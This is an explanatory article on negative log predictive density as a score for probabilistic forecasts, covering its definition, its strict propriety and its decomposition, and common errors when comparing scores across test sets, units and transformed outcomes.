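# Negative log predictive density: scoring probabilistic forecasts and estimating the score by Monte Carlo

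## What negative log predictive density measures

Negative log predictive density (NLPD) is a score for probabilistic forecasts. It depends only on the probability, or probability density, that each forecast gave to the value that occurred. The NLPD is the negative logarithm of that probability or density, averaged over many forecasts, and lower is better. Weather forecasters, statisticians and machine-learning researchers use the score, under half a dozen names, to judge models that predict a distribution of values instead of a single best guess.

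### From a best guess to a predictive density

A point forecast of tomorrow's noon temperature at London's Heathrow airport is one number, say 18 °C. A forecast distribution spreads probability over all the values the temperature might take. For example, a Gaussian with a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 2 puts about two-thirds of the probability between 16 and 20. A second forecast might have the same mean but a standard deviation of 5, which would give a very different probability of a hot day. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression* (2025) describes how a model can supply such a distribution by outputting a mean and a standard deviation for each input, whereas an ordinary model outputs only the mean.

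Temperature varies continuously, so the probability of any exact value is zero. The forecast is therefore a density, meaning probability per unit of the quantity. *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) also uses Heathrow as its example, and requires only that the density is never negative and integrates to one. Multiplying the density by the width of a narrow interval gives the probability of that interval. The Gaussian with standard deviation 2 peaks at a density of about 0.2 per degree, so an interval a tenth of a degree wide around 18 has a probability of about 2%.

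A probability density can exceed one, which makes the score negative. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, for example, peaks at 3.99 per degree. *Evaluation of Predictive Uncertainty*, in the Lightning UQ Box software documentation, wrongly gives the range of a Gaussian's values as 0 to 1, which is true only of probabilities. Anyone who believes this will mistake a valid negative score for a bug.

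Discrete outcomes are simpler because each has its own probability. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes football tournaments at the University of York in which everyone submits probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for each match. The term "predictive density" also covers this case, with probabilities in place of densities.

Most statistical models produce their predictive density in two stages. The first is the likelihood, the distribution of an observation given the parameters. For example, if a help desk receives calls at a steady average rate, a Poisson distribution with that rate gives the probability of each possible number of calls in an hour. Nobody observes the rate itself. Statisticians call an unobserved quantity like this a latent value when it differs from one observation to the next, as when each hour has its own log rate.

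The second stage deals with not knowing the parameters. Training data narrow them down without fixing them, and a Bayesian analysis expresses what remains uncertain as a posterior, the distribution of the parameters given the data. The predictive density is the likelihood averaged over that posterior. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013), in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, write it as an integral, which in slightly simpler notation is

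p(y | D) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ | D) dθ

where D stands for the training data, θ for the parameters (or latent value) and y for the new observation.

Suppose that, given the help desk's records, the call rate is equally likely to be 2 or 6 an hour. The Poisson probability of exactly 9 calls in an hour is 0.0002 at the first rate and 0.0688 at the second, so the predictive probability is their average, 0.0345. A plug-in forecast, which uses one best estimate and ignores the uncertainty around it, would use a rate of 4 and give 9 calls a probability of 0.0132. Averaging over the posterior moves probability from the middle of the range towards the extremes, so 4 calls are less probable under the average (0.112) than under the plug-in forecast (0.195).

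*Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) applies the same score to plug-in forecasts, exact posterior averages and averages over an approximate posterior. This is possible because computing the score requires only the final density, however the modeller arrived at it.

### The score for one observation and for a test set

For a single observation y, the score is

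NLPD = −log p(y | D)

where log is the natural logarithm. For a test set of N observations y₁, …, y_N that played no part in fitting the model, it is the mean

NLPD = −(1/N) Σ log p(yₙ | D)

with the density for each observation also depending on that observation's inputs, if there are any. A football forecaster who gives a win 0.5, a draw 0.3 and a loss 0.2 scores 0.693 if the team wins, 1.204 if it draws and 1.609 if it loses.

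NLPD is a scoring rule, a function that turns a forecast distribution and an outcome into a number. It is strictly proper, which means that the true distribution scores better on average than any other forecast.

For a Gaussian forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the logarithm breaks the density into two terms:

NLPD = ½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term depends only on the width of the forecast and grows as the forecast widens. The second is the squared error relative to that width, so a given error adds less to the score when the forecast is wide. Here σ is the standard deviation of the new observation, so it must include measurement noise as well as any uncertainty about the mean.

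| Standard deviation σ | Error 0 | Error 1 | Error 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.384 | 48.616 | 448.616 |
| 1 | 0.919 | 1.419 | 5.419 |
| 3 | 2.018 | 2.073 | 2.518 |

With σ = 1, an error of zero scores 0.919, because the density is only 0.399 at its peak. An error of 1 adds 0.5 to the score, and an error of 3 adds 4.5. The wide forecast in the last row starts from a worse score, but the same errors add little to it. The narrow forecast in the first row has the best score in the table when its error is zero, and a very bad one when it misses by ten standard deviations.

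If the three errors in the middle row came from three test points, the model's NLPD would be the mean of their scores, 2.586. Reversing the logarithm gives e^(−2.586), about 0.075, the geometric mean of the three densities. A geometric mean falls steeply when one of the values is close to zero, so a few very bad forecasts can dominate an NLPD.

NLPD is negative whenever the density exceeds one, so the −1.384 in the first row is an ordinary value. A score of zero means only that the density equals one, which depends on the units, so zero is not a perfect score or a threshold. If the 0.1 is in metres, the same forecast in centimetres has a standard deviation of 10 and scores 3.222 when the outcome equals the forecast mean.

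Unlike with continuous outcomes, the score for discrete outcomes cannot fall below zero, because a probability cannot exceed one. It reaches zero only when the forecast gave probability one to what happened. A natural baseline is a forecast that spreads probability evenly over K outcomes. It always scores log K, which is 1.099 for the three possible results of a football match.

The formula rewards two separate qualities, calibration and sharpness, which Gneiting and Raftery (2004) define in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Calibration is statistical agreement between the forecasts and the outcomes. For example, about 80% of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 80% happen. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. The slides for the Technical University of Denmark's *Predictive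 Uncertainty Challenge 2026* (2026), a student competition in classifying images, give the example of a model that assigns every image a probability of 1/57 for each class, which is perfectly calibrated but useless. Its NLPD is log 57, or 4.043. An equally well calibrated model that can distinguish some of the classes will have a lower NLPD.

### Surprise and code length

−log p can be read as a measure of how surprising an outcome is under the forecast. It is zero for an outcome to which the forecast assigned probability 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. *Scoring Rules*, an introduction on the Alignment Forum, gives "surprisal" as another name for the score.

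Information theory gives the score an exact meaning as a message length. Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, imagine two people who have the same forecast, one of whom learns the outcome and has to tell the other. Before the event, they agree on a code based on the forecast, with shorter messages for likelier outcomes. In the most efficient code, the message for an outcome with probability f takes −log₂ f bits. For the football forecast above, that is 1 bit to report a win, 1.74 for a draw and 2.32 for a loss. Averaged over many forecasts, the score is the average length of the message the recipient still needs after seeing the forecast, which is why Roulston and Smith call it "ignorance".

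Their logarithm has base 2, so the unit is the bit. Natural logarithms give nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the same score is about 44% larger in bits than in nats. The base doesn't change how forecasts rank.

The code-length interpretation requires rounding a continuous quantity, because reporting a temperature to infinitely many decimals would take an infinitely long message. If the sender rounds to steps of width Δ, the probability of the right step is roughly the density times Δ, so the message takes −log p(y) − log Δ nats. With σ = 0.1 and no error, rounding to the nearest 0.001 gives −1.384 + 6.908 = 5.524 nats, or about 8 bits, so the message has positive length even though the NLPD is negative. When two models predict the same quantity with the same rounding, the Δ term cancels from the difference between their scores.

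If one model's NLPD is d nats lower than another's, the first model gave the observed values e^d times as much density on geometric average. A gap of 0.1 nats is a factor of 1.105, and a gap of 0.693 nats (one bit) is a factor of two.

An outcome with a forecast probability of zero gets an infinite score, since the agreed code has no message for it. One such case in a test set makes the average infinite. Roulston and Smith think this is appropriate, because a forecaster who reports zero has said the outcome is impossible when it was only improbable. They recommend never reporting a zero that comes only from limited evidence. To forecast whether Heathrow would be warmer or colder than the seasonal average, they counted how many members of an ensemble, a set of simulations started from slightly different conditions, gave each result. They then added one fictitious member split equally between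 the two results. With 50 members all on the warm side, the cold side would have a probability of 0.5/51, just under 1%, and a cold day would score 4.6 nats.

### Names, signs and factors of two

The same quantity goes by many names, and the same name can be used with either sign. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, define the log score as −log f(y), so lower is better. Gneiting and Raftery define the logarithmic score as log p, a reward for the forecaster to maximise. In classification papers, the usual names are "log loss" and "negative log-likelihood". Deshpande and colleagues use "test log-likelihood" for the mean log predictive density over held-out data, and note that NLPD is its negative. These names use "likelihood" loosely, because for a Bayesian model the quantity inside the logarithm is normally the likelihood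 averaged over the posterior, not the likelihood at one parameter value.

Some authors sum the scores and others average them. Gelman and colleagues use the sum of the log predictive densities over all data points, which grows with the size of the data set. They also describe the deviance, which is the log density multiplied by −2. The deviance also differs from NLPD because its conventional definition uses a point estimate of the parameters. The table converts a mean log predictive density of −1.3 nats on 200 test points into other common forms.

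| Reported quantity | Value | Better |
|---|---|---|
| NLPD, or mean negative log-likelihood | 1.3 | lower |
| Mean log predictive density, or test log-likelihood | −1.3 | higher |
| Ignorance, in bits | 1.876 | lower |
| Sum of log predictive densities | −260 | higher |
| The same sum times −2 (the scale of the deviance) | 520 | lower |

The Dawid–Sebastiani score, which Krüger and colleagues list as log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ², also differs from NLPD by a factor of two. For a Gaussian forecast, it equals twice the NLPD minus log 2π. With σ = 1 and an error of 1, the Dawid–Sebastiani score is 1 and the NLPD is 1.419. Both scores rank Gaussian forecasts in the same order, but a gap of 0.2 between two models in the Dawid–Sebastiani score is a gap of 0.1 nats in NLPD.

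### Where the score and its name come from

Gneiting and Raftery credit the logarithmic score to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1952. According to Bröcker and Smith, Good suggested that the funding of Britain's Met Office should vary with its score. He also connected the score to comparing hypotheses. If two models have no parameters left to estimate, the difference between their summed log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities the two models assigned to the data. Good called this logarithm the weight of evidence.

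The name "negative log predictive density" came into use in machine learning half a century later, among researchers working on Gaussian processes, a family of regression models whose forecasts come with error bars. An early example is *Propagation of Uncertainty in Bayesian Kernel Models*, a 2003 conference paper by Quiñonero Candela, Girard and colleagues. They predicted a chaotic time series up to 100 steps ahead, using each prediction as input to the next, and averaged three measures over 200 starting points. The squared and absolute errors used only the mean of each forecast, while the NLPD also used its variance. The name spread further with a prediction challenge that asked entrants for distributions instead of point forecasts, described in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge* (Quiñonero-Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2006).

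## Why an honest forecast gets the best expected score

A competition that asks for probability distributions needs a scoring rule under which entrants cannot expect to improve their score by reporting a distribution they don't believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the problem to the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950 and credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the modern definition of such a rule, in 1956.

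### Proper and strictly proper rules

Suppose outcomes follow a distribution q and a forecaster announces p. Let S(p, y) be the score when y happens, with lower better, and let S(p, q) be the average of that score over outcomes drawn from q. The scoring rule is proper if

S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q)

for every p and q. In words, no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p and q are the same distribution, so that every other forecast does worse.

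A strictly proper rule encourages honesty because the inequality also applies when q is only what the forecaster believes. Someone who believes q expects the best score from announcing q, even if the belief is mistaken.

Squared error is proper but not strictly proper. If the score is the squared gap between the forecast's mean and the outcome, the true distribution gets the best expected score, but so does every other distribution with the same mean. A forecaster therefore has no reason to get the width of the distribution right.

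### The proof for NLPD

If outcomes follow q, the expected NLPD of a forecast p is −∫ q(y) log p(y) dy, with a sum in place of the integral for discrete outcomes. Adding and subtracting log q(y) inside the integral splits this into two parts:

S(p, q) = −∫ q(y) log q(y) dy + ∫ q(y) log [q(y)/p(y)] dy

The first part is the entropy of q, H(q). It is the expected score of the true distribution, and it doesn't depend on p, so the forecaster can't change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p), which is the extra expected NLPD from forecasting p when q is true.

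It remains to show that the KL divergence is never negative. Jensen's inequality states that, for a function that curves downwards as the logarithm does, the average of the function is at most the function of the average. Applying it to the ratio p/q, averaged over outcomes drawn from q, gives

−KL(q‖p) = ∫ q log (p/q) dy ≤ log ∫ q (p/q) dy = log ∫ p dy ≤ log 1 = 0

where the integrals run over the values that q allows, so p contributes at most one. The logarithm has no straight stretches, so the two sides are equal only if p/q is the same for every outcome. Since p and q both integrate to one, that ratio must be one. NLPD is therefore strictly proper, provided the entropy is finite.

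If the football forecast of 0.5 for a win, 0.3 for a draw and 0.2 for a loss matches the true probabilities, its expected score is the entropy, 1.030 nats. The even forecast of a third each scores 1.099, and the difference of 0.069 is the KL divergence. In coding, the KL divergence is the average extra message length when a code is built on the wrong probabilities.

We know the entropy of the true distribution only in invented examples, so an NLPD of 1.3 could come from a perfect forecast of something very uncertain or a poor forecast of something predictable. When two models are scored on the same outcomes, the entropy cancels, and the difference between their expected scores is the difference between their KL divergences from the truth. Krüger and colleagues accordingly treat scoring rules as tools for comparing models, and leave the question of whether a model is wrong to other checks.

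The result also explains maximum likelihood, a standard way of fitting models that chooses the parameters with the lowest average NLPD on the training data. With enough data, and under mild conditions, it finds the true distribution if the model can represent it. If the model can't, it finds the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the truth among those the model can represent.

### What goes wrong with an improper rule

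Scoring forecasters by the raw probability they gave to what happened would be simpler, but it would reward exaggeration. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7. A forecaster who announces 0.7 scores 0.7 when it happens and 0.3 when it doesn't, which averages 0.58. A forecaster who announces 1.0 scores 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, which averages 0.70.

| Announced probability | Average raw probability (higher is better) | Expected NLPD (lower is better) |
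|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.632 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.611 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.639 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.765 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | infinite |

NLPD is lowest at the honest 0.7. It is also quite flat there, so being wrong by 0.1 costs less than 0.03 nats.

The raw density has the same fault for continuous outcomes. For a standard normal variable, Gneiting and Raftery compare the true distribution with a uniform forecast on a narrow interval around zero. If the interval runs from −0.1 to 0.1, the uniform forecast has an average density of 0.398 and the honest forecast only 0.282. But the uniform forecast gives zero density to values that occur 92% of the time, so its expected NLPD is infinite.

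Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, found the same problem with less extreme forecasts. They simulated the lifetimes of 10,000 products, each the sum of three random parts. One forecaster knew the first two parts and knew that the third was exponentially distributed with a mean of one month. Another also knew the first two parts but took the mean of the third to be half a month. The mistaken forecaster had the higher average density, 0.670 to 0.502, but the correct forecaster had the lower, and so better, NLPD, 0.992 to 1.290. The gap of 0.298 nats is close to the KL divergence between the two exponential distributions, 0.307.

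Some published methods also use improper rules. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a 1990s rule, the predictive model choice criterion, which adds the forecast's variance to the squared error. If the outcome has a true variance of 1, an honest forecast averages 1 + 1 = 2. A forecast with the same mean but zero variance averages 1 + 0 = 1, which is better because lower scores are better under this rule.

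Weather forecasters often report a skill score, which is the share of the gap between a reference forecast's score and a perfect forecast's score that their own forecast closes. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. Subtracting a reference forecast's NLPD keeps the score proper, because the amount subtracted doesn't depend on the forecast under test.

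### Calibration and sharpness in one example

Let the outcome be y = x + e, where x and e are independent standard normal variables. Some forecasters see x beforehand, but nobody sees e. N(m, v) denotes a Gaussian with mean m and variance v.

A forecaster who never sees x should announce N(0, 2) every time, since the variances of x and e add up to 2. This scores 1.766 on average. A forecaster who sees x and uses it correctly announces N(x, 1) and scores 1.419 on average. Both are calibrated, meaning that when they announce a given distribution, the outcomes follow it. N(x, 1) is sharper because its standard deviation is 1 instead of 1.414.

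A third forecaster sees x but is overconfident and announces N(x, 0.25), with half the correct standard deviation. Its 80% interval contains only 48% of the outcomes. This forecast is the sharpest but has the worst score, 2.226.

Each expected score is the sum of three parts:

| Forecast | Entropy of the outcomes | Information gained | Miscalibration | Expected NLPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 2) | 1.766 | 0 | 0 | 1.766 |
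| N(x, 1) | 1.766 | −0.347 | 0 | 1.419 |
| N(x, 0.25) | 1.766 | −0.347 | +0.807 | 2.226 |

Seeing x improves the expected score by 0.347 nats. The overconfident forecaster gets this improvement but loses 0.807 nats by announcing too small a standard deviation, and so scores worse than the forecaster who knew nothing about x. This happens whenever the announced standard deviation is below about 0.61.

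Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every strictly proper score splits in this way. For NLPD the derivation needs only the proof above. Take all the occasions on which the forecaster announces p, and let q_p be the distribution that outcomes follow on those occasions. The expected score there is H(q_p) + KL(q_p‖p). Now let q̄ be the distribution of outcomes over all occasions. The average of H(q_p) falls short of H(q̄) by the average of KL(q_p‖q̄), so overall

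expected NLPD = H(q̄) − E[KL(q_p‖q̄)] + E[KL(q_p‖p)]

where E is the average over the forecasts announced. Bröcker calls the three terms uncertainty, resolution and reliability. The last name is confusing, because a large reliability term means an unreliable forecast. Bröcker's derivation covers outcomes with a finite number of possible values, and Waghmare and Ziegel give the same decomposition for general outcomes. The statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg had already found a similar result for yes-or-no events in 1982.

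Resolution depends on how much the forecasts distinguish one occasion from another. In the simulation by Taggart and colleagues, three forecasters issued correct distributions but knew different amounts about each product. The one who knew only the overall distribution of lifetimes scored 2.275, the one who knew the first of the three parts scored 1.858, and the one who knew two parts scored 0.992.

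For a calibrated forecaster, the reliability term is zero, so the expected NLPD equals the average entropy of the forecasts. Among calibrated forecasts, sharper ones, meaning those with lower average entropy, therefore get better expected scores. This fits Gneiting and Raftery's goal of making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

If a model's NLPD differs from the average entropy of its forecasts by more than sampling error, the model is miscalibrated. For example, N(x, 0.25) has an entropy of 0.726, so a forecaster who believes it expects a score of 0.726 but gets 2.226 on average.

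A forecaster can be miscalibrated even when the entropy and the expected score match. Suppose a forecaster reads x with the wrong sign and announces N(−x, 5). The errors have a variance of exactly 5, so the 80% intervals contain 80% of the outcomes, and both the entropy and the expected score are 2.224. But when this forecaster announces a mean of −2, the outcomes centre on +2. The miscalibration term in the decomposition is 0.805 nats. Correct average coverage is therefore weaker than calibration in Bröcker's sense, which requires the outcomes to match each forecast on the occasions when the forecaster issues it.

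### The cost of over- and underconfidence

Suppose the truth is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the forecast is Gaussian with standard deviation s and a mean that is off by b. The KL divergence is

log(s/σ) + (σ² + b²)/(2s²) − ½

When the forecast and the true distribution are both Gaussian with the same mean, the loss in expected score depends only on the ratio of their standard deviations. Forecasting half the true standard deviation worsens the expected score by 0.807 nats, and forecasting double worsens it by 0.318 nats.

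| Factor by which the width is wrong | Cost if too narrow (nats) | Cost if too wide (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.058 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 0.807 | 0.318 |
| 4 | 6.114 | 0.918 |
| 10 | 47.197 | 1.808 |

The asymmetry comes from the two terms of the Gaussian score. A forecast that is too narrow by a factor k multiplies the squared-error term by k², while one that is too wide by the same factor worsens the score mainly through the logarithm of k. For small mistakes the two penalties are nearly equal. Getting the standard deviation wrong by 10% in either direction worsens the expected score by about 0.01 nats, a difference that few test sets are large enough to reveal.

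A forecaster who is unsure of the right width should therefore lean towards the wide side. If the true standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, the Gaussian with the best expected score has a standard deviation of 1.46, the square root of the average variance.

The same applies to a possible error in the mean. If the true standard deviation is 1 and the mean is off by 1, a forecast that keeps the standard deviation at 1 has an expected NLPD 0.5 nats above that of the true distribution. Widening the standard deviation to 1.414 reduces the excess to 0.347 nats. Widening a forecast to allow for a model's errors can therefore improve its expected NLPD, even if the errors can't be removed.

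### Why the logarithm

Many scoring rules are strictly proper, including the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the announced probabilities and the result, counting the outcome that happened as 1 and the others as 0. The Brier score uses every probability in the forecast, while NLPD uses only the one given to the outcome that happened. If the team wins, a forecaster who gave 0.5 to a win, 0.3 to a draw and 0.2 to a loss has an NLPD of 0.693, and so does one who gave 0.5, 0.5 and 0, but their Brier scores are 0.38 and 0.50.

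Statisticians call a rule local if, like NLPD, it depends on the forecast only through the probability or density of what happened. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, a paper on the design of experiments, proved that locality leaves almost no choice of rule. With lower scores better, every proper local rule has the form

S(p, y) = −a log p(y) + f(y)

where a is a constant that is not negative. Changing a only changes the unit, for example from nats to bits. The term f(y) depends on the outcome alone, so it shifts every forecaster's score equally. If a is zero, the rule ignores the forecast and is not strictly proper.

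Three outcomes are enough to see why. Let s₁(p₁) be the score when outcome 1 happens, and likewise for outcomes 2 and 3. The expected score is q₁s₁(p₁) + q₂s₂(p₂) + q₃s₃(p₃). If honesty is best, moving a sliver of probability from one outcome to another must bring no gain at the honest forecast. This requires

q₁s₁′(q₁) = q₂s₂′(q₂) = q₃s₃′(q₃)

where the dash marks the slope of the function. Now hold q₃ fixed and trade probability between outcomes 1 and 2. The expression for outcome 3 stays the same, so the one for outcome 1 must too, whatever the value of q₁. Hence q₁s₁′(q₁) is a constant, −a. The slope of s₁ is −a/q₁, and the only functions with that slope are −a log q₁ plus a constant.

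This argument uses both of the theorem's main conditions, that the rule is smooth enough to have a slope and that there are more than two possible outcomes. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) states the second condition. With only two outcomes, there is no third to hold fixed. Every rule is then local, because the probability of one outcome determines the other's, and the Brier score is a counterexample to uniqueness. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer NLPD for yes-or-no forecasts.

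A looser definition of locality admits more rules. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper local scoring rules*, let the score depend also on derivatives of the density at the outcome, meaning its slope, its curvature and so on. They found new proper rules when the highest derivative is of even order, and none when it is of odd order. The best known is the Hyvärinen score, which uses the first two derivatives of the log density. For a Gaussian forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ it is

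−1/σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ⁴)

Multiplying a density by a constant doesn't change the derivatives of its logarithm, so the new rules work even when nobody can compute the constant that makes a model's density integrate to one. NLPD needs that constant. For discrete outcomes, *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) develops a counterpart in which the score may also depend on the probabilities of neighbouring outcomes.

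Polson and Zantedeschi (2025), in *Entropy-Regularized Inference*, derive the logarithm from a longer list of requirements. Besides locality and strict propriety, they require additivity, which means that a forecast gets the same total whether someone scores it in one step or in stages. If the football match ends in a draw, the NLPD is 1.204 in one step. In stages, it is 0.693 for "not a win" plus 0.511 for "a draw, given that it isn't a win", which also totals 1.204. The Brier score gives 0.78 in one step and 0.82 in two. With more than two outcomes and a smooth rule, Bernardo's theorem already picks out the logarithm without additivity, but the property is still useful. For instance, it makes the log score of a whole time series the sum of the scores of its one-step-ahead forecasts.

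None of this shows that a score ought to be local, which is a matter of dispute.

### What propriety does not settle

Propriety concerns expected scores, so an honest forecaster can lose to a dishonest one on any particular set of outcomes. In the earlier example of an event with probability 0.7, a rival who announces 0.8 has a worse expected NLPD than the honest forecaster, 0.639 against 0.611, but scores better whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The rival still comes out ahead 38% of the time over 10 such events, and about 11% of the time over 100. Exaggerating can help a forecaster in a short contest where only first place counts.

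Propriety guarantees only that the true distribution gets the best expected score. It doesn't determine how the other forecasts rank. The table gives the expected scores of four forecasts of y = x + e under three strictly proper rules, where lower is better. One of the rules is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which gives credit for probability placed near the outcome.

| Forecast | NLPD | Hyvärinen score | CRPS |
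|---|---|---|---|
| N(x, 1), correct | 1.419 | −0.500 | 0.564 |
| N(x, 4), too wide | 1.737 | −0.219 | 0.656 |
| N(0, 2), ignores x | 1.766 | −0.250 | 0.798 |
| N(x, 0.25), too narrow | 2.226 | 4.000 | 0.610 |

All three rules rank N(x, 1) first, but each orders the rest differently. The overconfident forecast is last by NLPD and second by CRPS. The rankings come from exact expected scores, so more test data would not change them. Waghmare and Ziegel conclude that the choice of rule has to suit the application, since it determines which imperfect forecast scores best.

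Bröcker explains why strictly proper rules can rank the same two forecasts differently. A miscalibrated forecast may be better informed than its rival, and the rules weight information and miscalibration differently. The ranking of two calibrated forecasts can also depend on the rule if each uses information that the other lacks. The ranking is the same under every strictly proper rule if both forecasts are calibrated and one contains all the information in the other and more.

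## Setting up the test so that the scores can be compared

Two NLPDs are comparable only if both models forecast the same observations, from the same information and in the same units. Software rarely checks these conditions, and most violations still produce a plausible number. The resulting error in the comparison can be many times larger than the real difference between the models.

### Which observations to hold out

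Fitting moves a model's forecasts towards its training data, so the model tends to score better on those data than on new data. Suppose a linear regression estimates 10 coefficients by least squares from 50 observations, with a known noise standard deviation of 1. On average, its plug-in forecasts score 1.319 on those 50 observations and 1.519 on new observations at the same inputs, where the true distribution scores 1.419. With 20 coefficients, the gap between the training and test scores doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 nats.

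*Cross-validation FAQ* (Vehtari, 2020) points out that the choice of what to hold out determines what the test measures. In a psychology experiment, holding out single trials tests predictions for people whose other trials were used to fit the model. Holding out all the data from some participants tests predictions for new people, which is usually the more interesting question.

With time series, a random split can turn a forecasting test into a test of filling gaps. Suppose a quantity changes each day by an independent Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who knows the values on the days before and after a missing day can forecast it with a variance of ½, and scores 1.072 on average. The best forecast for tomorrow has a variance of 1 and scores 1.419, and the best forecast for a week ahead has a variance of 7 and scores 2.392. To test week-ahead forecasts, the tester should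 cut the series at a date, fit the model only to earlier data, score the forecast for seven days later, and repeat with later dates. Vehtari calls this approach leave-future-out. He adds that the split doesn't always have to match the task exactly, because another split sometimes gives a much less noisy estimate with only a small bias.

Information about the test outcomes can also leak into a model indirectly, when someone chooses the model's settings by looking at test scores or when the test set contains near-copies of training points. The Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge, which Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues organised in 2004 and 2005, provides an example. Kohonen and Suomela (2005) came first, second and last in its three regression tasks, and they describe their entries in *Lessons Learned in the Challenge*.

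Kohonen and Suomela won the Outaouais task, which had 37 input variables and 29,000 training points. They found that 23 of the inputs sorted the data into about 3,500 groups, typically of 13 or 14 points, and that almost every group contained both training and test points. Within a group, the target changed slowly along one input that behaved like time. They therefore forecast each test point from its nearest neighbour in the group, and took the spread from the differences between training points a similar time apart. Their NLPD was −0.88, against −0.65 for the runner-up, although some competitors had a lower mean squared error (0.038 against their 0.056).

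In their slides, they ask whether they had modelled the phenomenon or abused the data set. The answer depends on the intended use. The test was fair if future points will come from the same groups, but if they will come from new groups, the organisers should have held out whole groups.

Kohonen and Suomela came last in the Stereopsis task, which was to predict distances from pairs of camera coordinates. They guessed that the data came from a target moved through a grid with ten layers. Their method assigned each point to a layer and then forecast a narrow Gaussian around a surface fitted to that layer. It had put every validation point in the right layer by a wide margin, so they gave no probability to a wrong assignment. It then predicted 499 of the 500 test points well but put one in the wrong layer, which ruined their score. Under a Gaussian forecast, a miss of k standard deviations adds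 k²/2 to that point's score, or k²/1000 to the average over 500 points, so a single miss of 100 standard deviations adds 10 nats to the average. Kohonen and Suomela suggest that moving the target to random positions instead of through a grid might have avoided the problem. Anyone comparing two averages should look at the largest individual scores first.

### Score the observation, not the latent value

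A regression model usually separates an underlying value from the noise in measuring it. Suppose its forecast of the underlying value has a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the measurement is 1 away from the forecast mean. The variances add up to 1.01, which gives the correct score of 1.419. Leaving out the noise gives a variance of 0.01 and a score of 48.6.

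The mistake also makes a model's score worse as the model learns. With more training data, the standard deviation of the underlying value might fall to 0.05. The correct score would hardly change, but the score without the noise would rise to 197.9.

One way to catch this mistake is to divide each squared error by the forecast variance and average the results. The average should be near 1 for a Gaussian forecast of the right width. In this example it is 101 when the forecast variance leaves out the noise.

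A user can mistakenly add the noise twice when a software package has already included it. This mistake is harder to spot. The forecast variance becomes 2.01, and the expected score rises by only 0.095 nats, from 1.424 to 1.519.

The terminology makes both mistakes easy to make. *Triply-Scalable Equivariant Gaussian Process Modeling* (Steinert and Ginsbourger, 2026), in its review of Gaussian process methods, gives a formula for the "exact posterior predictive distribution" of the latent value. Scoring a noisy measurement requires adding the noise variance to the variance of that distribution. If the test values contain no noise, as in deterministic simulation output, the latent distribution should be scored as it is. With a Poisson or other non-Gaussian likelihood, there is no separate variance to add, because averaging the likelihood over the posterior already accounts for the noise.

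### Units and transformed outcomes

Changing the outcome from metres to centimetres divides every density by 100, so every score rises by log 100, or 4.605 nats. The difference between two models stays the same as long as both use the same units.

Percentage improvements in NLPD are therefore meaningless for continuous outcomes. If the outcome is measured in metres, a fall in NLPD from 2.0 to 1.8 looks like a 10% improvement, but in centimetres the same models score 6.605 and 6.405, an improvement of 3%.

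Many programs standardise the outcome before fitting, by subtracting the mean of the training data and dividing by their standard deviation s. Adding log s to a score computed on the standardised outcome converts it to the original units. For heights with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the correction is 2.303 nats.

A logarithm stretches some parts of the scale more than others, so the correction differs from point to point. A narrow interval of width w around y has a width of about w/y on the log scale. The interval contains the same probability on either scale, so the density of y is the density of log y divided by y. Taking negative logarithms and averaging gives

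NLPD for y = NLPD for log y + mean of log y

where the mean is over the test points. The factor 1/y is the Jacobian of the transformation, its rate of change at y. The poster of *Jacobian correction to likelihood of transformed response*, a question on the forum of the statistical software Stan, understood the need for a Jacobian but not where the logarithm came from. It is there because the score is a logarithm, which turns division by y into the addition or subtraction of log y.

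Suppose the test outcomes y are 10, 20 and 30. One model forecasts that log y is Gaussian with mean 2.9 and standard deviation 0.6. The other forecasts that y itself is Gaussian with mean 20 and standard deviation 8.

| Outcome y | Log model, scored on log y | log y | Log model, scored on y | Gaussian model of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 2.303 | 3.206 | 3.780 |
| 20 | 0.421 | 2.996 | 3.417 | 2.998 |
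| 30 | 0.757 | 3.401 | 4.158 | 3.780 |
| Mean | 0.694 | 2.900 | 3.594 | 3.519 |

Without the correction, the log model appears to win by 2.8 nats. With it, the log model loses by 0.075.

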